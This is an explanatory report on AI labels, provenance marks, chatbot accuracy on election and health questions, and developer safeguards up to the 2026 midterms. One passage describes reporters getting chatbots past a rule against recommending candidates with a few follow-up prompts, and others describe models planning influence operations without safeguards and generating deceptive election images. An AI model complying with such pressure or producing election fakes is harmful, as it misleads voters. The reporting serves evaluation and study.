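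Platforms also remove marks themselves. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the provenance data was gone, although OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still recognise their own companies' files. A user who downloads a picture from one platform and uploads it to another may therefore remove its provenance data unintentionally. Viewers may also have to look for a label. On Instagram, only 60% of the AI labels in the researchers' larger collection of posts were visible without opening the description.

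### Cartoons in place of photographs

Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI introduced a measure that doesn't depend on platforms. ChatGPT now produces a cartoon-style illustration when users request scenes of election interference or images that may discourage voting. This is meant to keep viewers from mistaking an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. OpenAI's ban on election interference still applies to the cartoons.

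The drawing style works as a mark that every viewer can see and that survives a screenshot. Someone who wants a realistic image of a library with chained doors would have to redraw the cartoon with another tool, which they could have used from the start. This is an advantage because platforms often fail to show labels.

Labels and watermarks take little away from much satire, since political cartoons worked well enough before anyone could fake a photograph. A cartoonist can still show the mayor padlocking the library, and a newspaper can still illustrate an editorial about closing polling places.

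The burden falls on people who need realistic images. A teacher preparing a lesson on fake news wants an example that could fool the class. A deadpan parody may depend on looking like a news photograph for a second or two. Voters who waited six hours in the rain may want a realistic reconstruction of the queue, because a cartoon could make their complaint look trivial. Their image might also count as one that "may discourage voting", even though its purpose is to get the county to buy more voting machines. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate and no examples of which images would or wouldn't count.

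Changing an image's style does not help when the falsehood is in the words. A cartoon telling people to vote by text message could mislead them just as well as a photograph. For invented scenes, though, changing the style is a much better compromise than refusing, because most users with a lawful purpose still get something they can use.

### What labels do to belief in false posts

Wittenberg and colleagues tested different label wordings on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some participants saw a small label beneath the image and others saw no label. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

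In the first experiment, a label reading "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. A "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27. In the second experiment, a statement that AI had generated the image, combined with a warning that it could mislead people, reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to about the 37th percentile.

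These effects are modest, and the plain "AI-generated" label did not measurably change people's willingness to share the post. People share things for many reasons besides believing them. The effects could well be smaller in a real feed, where everything else on the screen also draws people's attention.

Some persuasion doesn't depend on believing that a picture is genuine. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky found that fake videos still influenced viewers who had been warned. With written arguments, a label may make no difference. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues tested AI-written messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points with or without a label. Most participants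 believed the label, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a good argument for paying student athletes is no worse if a machine wrote it, and readers are sensible to judge it on its merits.

### What labels do to belief in true posts

Every post in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so a participant who distrusted anything with a label would have been right every time. Researchers have to include true posts to find out whether labels help people judge better or merely make them more suspicious.

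Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants true and false headlines, some written by people and some by ChatGPT, and asked how accurate the headlines were or how willing participants were to share them. In the first of their two studies, an "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false. The researchers also deliberately put the label on some human-written headlines, to imitate a platform's errors, and it lowered those ratings by about as much. A "False" label, which they put only on false headlines, lowered ratings by 9.33 points.

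Most of these experiments recruited volunteers from online panels, who may not be typical of the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a more representative probability sample of British adults and also found that a label made an article seem less accurate.

Labels on images show a similar pattern. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts each, which combined true and false claims with AI-made and human-made pictures. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82.1% when they were not. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall,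 they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels (0.41 against 0.47 on a scale where zero means guessing). The difference only just reached statistical significance, so the result is better evidence that labels failed to improve people's judgement than that they harmed it.

The label indicates how a picture was made, but many people take it as a judgment on whether the claim is true. A "False" label avoids this confusion and has a stronger effect, but using one on a disputed medical claim would mean taking sides, which the platform was supposed to avoid by using a neutral label.

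### The posts without labels

If some fakes have labels, readers may assume that unlabeled content has passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. The warnings raised the credibility of unmarked headlines by about a third as much as they lowered the credibility of marked ones.

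Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with AI images and half with real news photographs. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images had one. A label lowered people's belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. For unlabelled pictures, belief rose by about 0.02.

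On those figures, labelling one fake offsets the extra belief in nearly five unlabelled falsehoods. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, there are two unlabelled fakes for every labelled one, so labelling would still reduce false belief on balance. But feeds also contain real photographs with false captions, and enough of those could mean that labelling increases false belief overall.

This is only a rough calculation. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a clear gain in belief only for the real photographs, where belief was warranted, and the smaller gain for unlabelled fakes could have been due to chance. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result is more worrying because the unlabelled posts that gained belief were false.

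People can also doubt genuine pictures. LeeYouk describes the "liar's dividend", in which someone caught on camera escapes blame by claiming the footage is AI-made. A signed record could help a photographer rebut that claim. But if viewers come to expect a signature, they may be less likely to believe a bystander whose old phone can't add one.

### Free-speech objections

The experiments support the complaint that labels stigmatize lawful work. A truthful headline loses credibility because of how it was written. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Labels may also hurt a local candidate who uses AI images because they can't afford a photographer. Scott Brennen's team at New York University showed people advertisements for invented candidates with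 the AI notices that Michigan or Florida requires. Such notices might hurt the candidates who use them, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

People may already be suspicious of news images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Interest in the outlet's newsletter was about ten percentage points lower among those who thought their picture was AI-generated, even when it was real. Labels slightly reduced this drop in interest, perhaps because readers gave the outlet some credit for honesty, but did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where a picture came from.

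Defenders of labels can also say that stigma is a smaller burden than refusal, but this applies only to pictures the developer would otherwise have refused to make. Most AI pictures are of things like dogs, kitchens and birthday cakes, which no developer would refuse, so labeling them adds a burden with little benefit to anyone. This is a good reason to save prominent labels for realistic scenes that could mislead people, and to use only invisible marks on the rest.

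Labels on trivial edits are harder to defend. LeeYouk interviewed a creator who had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a page layout and feared that a label would make viewers assume AI had made the whole post. Another creator described the backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust colours in an animation. These fears are reasonable, since readers in Altay and Gilardi's second study took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label had no detectable effect.

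The obvious remedy is to exempt small edits. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on the EU's labelling rules do this for cropping, colour adjustment and similar changes. Platforms can also explain what the AI did. LeeYouk built a trial feed in which creators mark the altered part of a picture and give their reasons. The fifteen viewers in the trial used the explanations, though liking a disclosure did not always lead them to trust the picture. On a real platform, few people may read such explanations. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that in October 2024 users saw labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook, but acted on the label for fewer than 6 million. If hardly anyone opens the details, the label's short text has to be accurate.

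Provenance data can also threaten anonymity, because a C2PA record can include the author's name and the file's editing history. Someone who photographs intimidation outside a polling place, or draws a rude cartoon of the police chief, may have good reasons to keep both private. Stripping the data protects them but makes their picture look less trustworthy. One reply is that viewers only need to know which tool made a picture, which a record can show without naming the person. But a company that keeps logs might still be able to match the picture to an account, so users also need to know how long it keeps those logs. More detailed disclosure would make the problem worse. LeeYouk's trial feed shows each creator's past disclosures to help viewers decide whom to trust, but an anonymous source who opens a new account for every post would have none to show.

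## How well do the election safeguards work?

Labels help only with material that people share. A voter who asks a chatbot for the registration deadline may act on the answer without showing it to anyone, so the answer itself has to be right. In early 2024, chatbots answered such questions incorrectly about half the time.

That January, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others put voters' questions to five models, according to the organisers' article in the Las Vegas Sun. Burke (2024) reported in *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* that the participants rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds wrong. Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California. Four of the five models gave a Nevada registration deadline weeks before Election Day, although the state has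 allowed same-day registration since 2019. The organisers, the AI Democracy Projects (2024), worried that many small mistakes like these could frustrate voters into giving up.

The organisers tested the models through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the public chatbots' safeguards. A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because people don't normally use chatbots that way. His objection was reasonable, particularly for Gemini, because Google had already announced that its public chatbot would refuse many election questions. But other companies build products on these models, and the spokesman wasn't sure whether Meta's guide for those companies mentioned elections.

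### What ISD found in June 2026

De la Fuente and colleagues designed a much larger test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states, 15 that an ordinary voter might ask and five that contained a false or misleading claim. They put every question to six models in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 prompts. For the ordinary questions, they first wrote full answers from official sources, including the relevant deadlines and exceptions. A language model compared each response with the full answer, and seven analysts then graded the responses by hand.

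In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were essentially correct but unclear or missing something the voter needed, and 12% were outdated or wrong. These categories add up to 99%, so almost none of the answers were refusals, a big change from 2024, when Gemini refused to answer election questions.

| Model | Accurate and complete answers, English | Hedged on a false claim, English |
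|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 4% or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 4% or less |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 4% or less |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 4% or less |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 22% |

Each figure in the first column comes from 150 answers, so it has a margin of error of several points. The order of the bottom four could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini lead by too much for chance to be a likely explanation.

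Some of the errors could have kept people's votes from being counted. In 2026, Arizona gave voters five calendar days after the election to confirm a signature that officials could not verify, but every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days in at least one answer. A voter who relied on that answer would have thought the deadline was Tuesday, November 10, two days after the real one. Other errors were less dangerous. In at least one language, all six models gave Pennsylvanians the incorrect information that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could disqualify a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A voter who believed this would probably just date the envelope carefully.

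When nearly every model makes the same mistake, as in Arizona, it is probably because the current rule is hard to find online. In Ohio, by contrast, the best model gave accurate and complete answers 83% of the time and the worst did so 30% of the time, though all of them could search the same web.

Searching the web seems to improve answers a great deal. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, probably because the model had not looked anything up. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern in California's race for governor. Models that searched the web picked up news within hours, while some answers from training data mentioned a candidate's 2020 run for president but not his current run for governor.

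The models also give better help to voters who already know what to ask. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but if a voter leaves it out, officials can check the signature instead. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number and only four explained the signature check.

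ISD's figures probably overstate the errors a typical voter saw in the autumn. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, and they tested in June, before OpenAI had added Democracy Works' voting data to ChatGPT. They also used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's. In other respects the test was easier than real life, because each conversation was a single clear question from a user with no history. Real users ask follow-up questions, and their chatbots may remember earlier conversations. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT-led project studying how much this matters, but the researchers think it is too early for firm conclusions.

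### Why the error rates differ so much

Other tests in 2026 produced failure rates from about 5% to 90%. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found the lowest rate when he checked answers about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that most of the answers were accurate 92% to 95% of the time.

In October the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published the results that McQue later reported for NPR. Its researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI products, covering 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong. Only 5.9% could have misled a voter into an error such as missing a deadline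 or skipping a required step.

Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbots, reported far worse results in May. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

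In the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't happening, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

| Test | Task | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
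| Greene | When, where and how to vote | Inaccurate answer | 5–8% |
| Gardner | Common questions about voting | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner | Common questions about voting | Outdated or wrong statement | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voters' questions in ten states | Outdated or wrong answer | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voters' questions in ten states | Anything less than accurate and complete | 29% |
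| Bloomberg Law, on Forum AI | Election questions in a news test | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Full voter guide for an address | Congressional district missing | 48% |
| Bloomberg Law, on Forum AI | Election questions in a news test | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Much of the difference between the results comes from what the testers counted. In Forum AI's test, more than half of the election answers failed without containing a factual error. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is slanted or a source is good enough, but they are much less likely to disagree about a registration deadline. The rates of outdated or wrong answers to questions about how to vote fall between 5% and 14% in the results of Greene, IFPG and ISD.

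Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If a chatbot gets each fact right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, an answer with one fact will be wrong 2% of the time. An answer with 20 facts will contain at least one error about 33% of the time, because the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The same chatbot could therefore look excellent when tested on election dates and poor when tested on voter guides, which contain many facts.

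An average also depends on which products it includes. In IFPG's test, Claude gave outdated or wrong information in one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. An average that counts every product equally is a poor guide to ChatGPT's error rate.

Anthropic objected to IFPG's use of the developer interface, but other tests produced similar rankings. ChatGPT also clearly beat Claude in ISD's test, and Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports Forum AI accuracy scores of 91.1% for ChatGPT and 58.9% for Claude. The tests asked such different questions that they would be unlikely to agree by accident.

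Chatbots have almost certainly improved since 2024, although no group has repeated the original test with the same questions and graders. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that accuracy rose over rounds of testing in late 2025 and early 2026, but the chatbots were still inconsistent about sending voters to official state websites. Partnerships with data providers have not solved the problem. Schaul and Duncan found significant errors from both ChatGPT and Claude, often because the chatbot had cited an inaccurate website that appeared to have used AI to produce its content.

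### When the question contains a falsehood

Chatbots handle well-known conspiracy theories better than questions about deadlines. ISD asked leading questions about claims such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and affirmed it in 4 of 300. No model affirmed such claims in more than two of its 50 answers.

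Most of the remaining answers were hedged, and some of that hedging may have been reasonable. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. But the state ordered a new congressional election in 2019 after a political operative illegally handled absentee ballots, so a flat denial that this ever happens there would also be misleading.

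The Brennan Center for Justice, a voting-rights and legal-policy institute at New York University, found similar strengths in a brief published in August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots his team tested consistently challenged election conspiracies. But most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. This is a serious weakness because checking claims is one of the main uses of chatbots during elections.

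Models can counter old falsehoods more easily than new ones, because journalists and officials have already published thousands of rebuttals to the old ones. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and was linked to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who used these tools to check the video could have become more convinced that it was true.

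Foreign propaganda seems to fall between these cases. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, an expert on how people check online information, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if their students did as well with a search engine.

### Did fewer refusals mean more falsehoods?

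NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. It asked about each claim neutrally, then with a leading question, and finally as someone who wanted help spreading it. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard also found that the share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period.

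| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots may have repeated more falsehoods partly because developers stopped them from refusing to answer. In 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts, and 26% of those answers were false. If they had answered the rest with the same error rate, 26% of all responses would have been false, which accounts for about half of the rise. The other half may have occurred because the questions they used to refuse were harder, or because web searches led them to propaganda sites, which is NewsGuard's explanation.

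The claims also changed between audits. Each audit used only about ten, so one or two unusually difficult claims could move the total by several points. A third of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist, so the 35% includes both ordinary mistakes and help for someone trying to deceive, and doesn't measure the error rate for honest users.

NewsGuard sells its ratings and its data on false claims, and AI companies are among the potential buyers, so it benefits when chatbots appear to need these products. This commercial interest is a reason to prefer tests by groups without one, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's figures wrong.

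By the same figures, the chatbots also debunked more claims in 2025, because correct answers replaced nearly half of the refusals that disappeared. The six models ISD tested almost always answered and almost never agreed with the false claim. These results suggest that developers don't have to make chatbots refuse questions to keep them from repeating falsehoods, at least for familiar election claims.

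### What Anthropic's test leaves out

Developers also test their own safeguards, and their scores can be much higher. In April 2026 Anthropic described a test with 300 harmful election prompts, such as requests to write misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them, or all but one.

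Two months later, ISD's analysts judged only 64% of the English answers from Sonnet 4.6 accurate and complete. Both results can be right, because Anthropic measured whether Claude helped with legitimate requests and declined harmful ones, so a helpful answer that gave the wrong Arizona deadline could pass. In another Anthropic test, questions about the midterms triggered a web search 92% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 95% for Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic did not report whether the answers were correct after the search.

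Including legitimate requests was a good choice, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. But the result depends on how hard the prompts were. A request to write election misinformation is easy to recognise as harmful, while a request for a notice about a new polling place could be either legitimate or harmful. Anthropic's announcement does not include the number of ambiguous prompts. Even a perfect score on 300 harmful prompts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, and a determined user can try a few hundred times.

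Longer conversations were harder for Claude. Anthropic simulated users who worked step by step towards an influence operation, which is a coordinated effort to manipulate public opinion, for example with fake personas. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

NPR's reporters more easily got past a different safeguard, the rule against recommending candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes how they posed as three New York voters with different politics. Five chatbots declined to recommend anyone at first. After two or three prompts, sometimes with just a claim to be "in a hurry", four of them gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates to consider. Only Gemini kept declining. A list that matches a voter's stated views need not contain misinformation, but the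 experiment shows how much a test can miss if it stops after the first reply. Anthropic replied that such requests appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in a week in September.

The best evidence that Anthropic's safeguards have an effect comes from testing the same models with and without them. The company tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half without them. Most other tests don't make this comparison, so they usually can't show how much of a model's good behaviour is due to a safeguard.

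### Requests for fakes

Image generators performed worse than chatbots. The Brennan Center asked six of them for deceptive scenes, such as a dumpster full of ballots, and repeated the tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind the generators. Some of these images would be harmless, but someone could add a false caption to a realistic picture of the dumpster and present it as evidence of a fraud that never happened.

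Company investigators catch some abuse after the safeguards fail. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write news stories under their names. By then, according to Ahmed, they had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets had published them.

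### How much harm has AI done to elections?

Research on the 2024 elections found less damage than many had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined every case in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, such as when campaigns used AI to translate a speech, and argued that people could have produced most of the deceptive examples cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but warned that researchers had little data on how such disinformation affected voters.

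Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the previous cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The multiple is so large partly because the implied total for 2024 is only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements, and Republicans then lost heavily. Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won his race.

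Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the ads did not change how people voted. This is plausible, but election results alone cannot establish it, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and an ad can win votes for a candidate who still loses. Many AI-made ads are also honest, so even a clear effect on voters would not show that deception worked.

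Controlled experiments give more reason for concern. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers usually find for television advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about ten points. The chatbots relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, though some of the claims were false.

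Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 models (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, *Science*, 2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So a campaign that cares only about persuasion may get a chatbot that misleads people, even if no one on its staff intended that.

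These experiments measured what happens when people agree to discuss politics with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. Getting voters to do that during a campaign is much harder. Bode and Groome report that, in two large collections of real conversations, people asked political questions mainly to get facts and much less often for advice on how to vote. OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots may prevent some of this persuasion, but a rule against falsehoods would stop only persuasion that relies on inaccurate claims.

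Wrong answers about voting probably affect more people at present than persuasive chatbots do. If the eight or nine million adults who asked chatbots how to vote each asked one question, and IFPG's 5.9% applies, about half a million people got an answer that could have misled them. Most would still have voted without trouble, because they checked elsewhere or had already met the deadline. Nobody has measured how many lost their vote, but if, for illustration, one in 50 of the half million did, that would be 10,000 people nationwide. That would rarely change a result, except perhaps in a very close local race, but those people would have lost their vote through no fault of their own.

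Some voters might have been misinformed even without AI. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tools should be compared with what voters would otherwise do, and that few would spend hours at the county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

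Chatbots' mistakes are harder to correct than newspapers'. If a newspaper prints the wrong deadline, the county can see it and ask for a correction the same day. A chatbot gives its wrong answer in a private conversation, and may give the next voter a different one. Election officials who learn of a mistake may not know whom to call. Bode and Groome report a sizable communication gap between these officials and the AI companies.

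## What is different about health misinformation?

A voter who doubts a chatbot's answer about a deadline can settle the question by checking the county's website. Most health questions have no such official answer. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

One wrong answer about medicine can put someone in hospital, whereas a lie about a polling place has to reach many voters before it can change a result. In 2025 doctors in Washington State described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not tell exactly what the chatbot had written. When they asked an older version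 of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer mentioned bromide.

The right answer also depends on the patient. Ibuprofen is a sensible suggestion for most adults with a headache, but a bad one for someone with a stomach ulcer or a woman late in pregnancy. A model can look up a polling place, but it can learn about the ulcer only if the user mentions it or the model asks.

Expert opinion also changes, but less clearly than election law, which usually changes on a known date. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, told vaccinated people they could mostly stop wearing masks, then advised them to wear masks again as the Delta variant spread. *Crisis Messaging Journeys* (2025) describes how the changes led to accusations that the CDC was colluding with teachers' unions. People also shared accurate CDC figures on Twitter as evidence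 that the pandemic was a hoax. A model whose training ended between the two announcements would have kept giving the earlier advice.

### The developers' health rules

Anthropic forbids users from creating or spreading "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues". Read literally, this ban could cover many diet books. It has no exception for questions on which scientists disagree, and it does not specify who decides what is misleading.

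Anthropic has separate rules for personal medical recommendations. If a clinic uses Claude to diagnose a patient or suggest a dose, a qualified person must review the advice before the patient gets it, and the clinic must disclose that it used AI. General information about a condition is exempt, as is help understanding a diagnosis a doctor has already given.

OpenAI's usage policy has no specific rule on health misinformation, though its ban on deceit and fraud would cover someone selling a fake cure. Its health rules mostly concern companies that build products on its models. These companies may not imply that the AI has professional credentials, or offer others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also need human review before they automate high-stakes medical actions.

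An earlier version of the licensing clause caused some confusion in October 2025, when a widely shared post claimed that OpenAI had banned health advice from ChatGPT. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for developers to protect themselves from legal claims. That seems fair, since the clause did not change the chatbot's answers. The current wording refers to tools that advise "others", which makes it clearer that someone asking about their own rash isn't breaking the rule.

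The guidance for the model itself is more useful to patients. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, directs them to inform users without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. In one example, a user gets dizzy after standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains that the typical cause is a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists possible reasons such as dehydration and certain medicines, suggests standing up slowly, and explains when to see a doctor. Answering only "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. That diagnosis may well be correct, but the model cannot examine the patient. In a parallel example about buying shares, a reply containing only disclaimers also breaks the rule.

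### Training a model to answer

Safe completions give a model a general incentive to answer by rewarding it for being helpful within safety limits. OpenAI relies on doctors to define a good health answer. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example answers. The physicians describe what an ideal answer would contain and point out what a model missed. OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading an answer.

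Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever. A hypothetical rubric gives two points for asking the child's age and how long the fever has lasted, four for listing the signs that need urgent care, two for explaining that the medicine dose depends on weight, and one for suggesting a call to the doctor. It takes away five for recommending aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. A model that replied only "please call your doctor" would get one point out of nine. If a developer rewards high scores in training, the model learns to answer, and to ask questions when it needs more information. OpenAI presents its rubrics mainly as a way to measure progress and gives less detail about their role in training.

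OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above those the first group wrote. In ordinary use, the share of health responses in which a monitor flagged at least one factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate, and a fall from 10% to 2.9% would matter much more to patients than a fall from 1% to 0.29%. The figure also excludes any problems the monitor missed.

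### How often are health answers wrong?

Independent tests give very different error rates, as they do for elections. One of the highest comes from a *BMJ Open* study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). The researchers chose these subjects because they attract misinformation. They ran the test in February 2025, as BMJ Future Health (2026) reports, so the models were more than a year old when the study came out.

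For more ordinary questions, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients unsafe.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The median conversation scored 6, but about one in five scored 3 or lower, which the researchers counted as high-risk. The high-risk share was between 33% and 48% for questions about symptoms or the care of a condition.

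The judge then rescored the same answers with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for that user. Ratings changed the most for fitness advice, which had seemed among the safest subjects. Exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can injure someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

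The researchers rated each conversation's safety by its worst answer, so a long conversation had more chances to count as high-risk. The judge was a model rather than a doctor, and *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which AI judges barely agreed with one another on absolute scores. The comparison between the two rounds is more reliable than the one-in-five rate, because the same judge scored the same answers both times.

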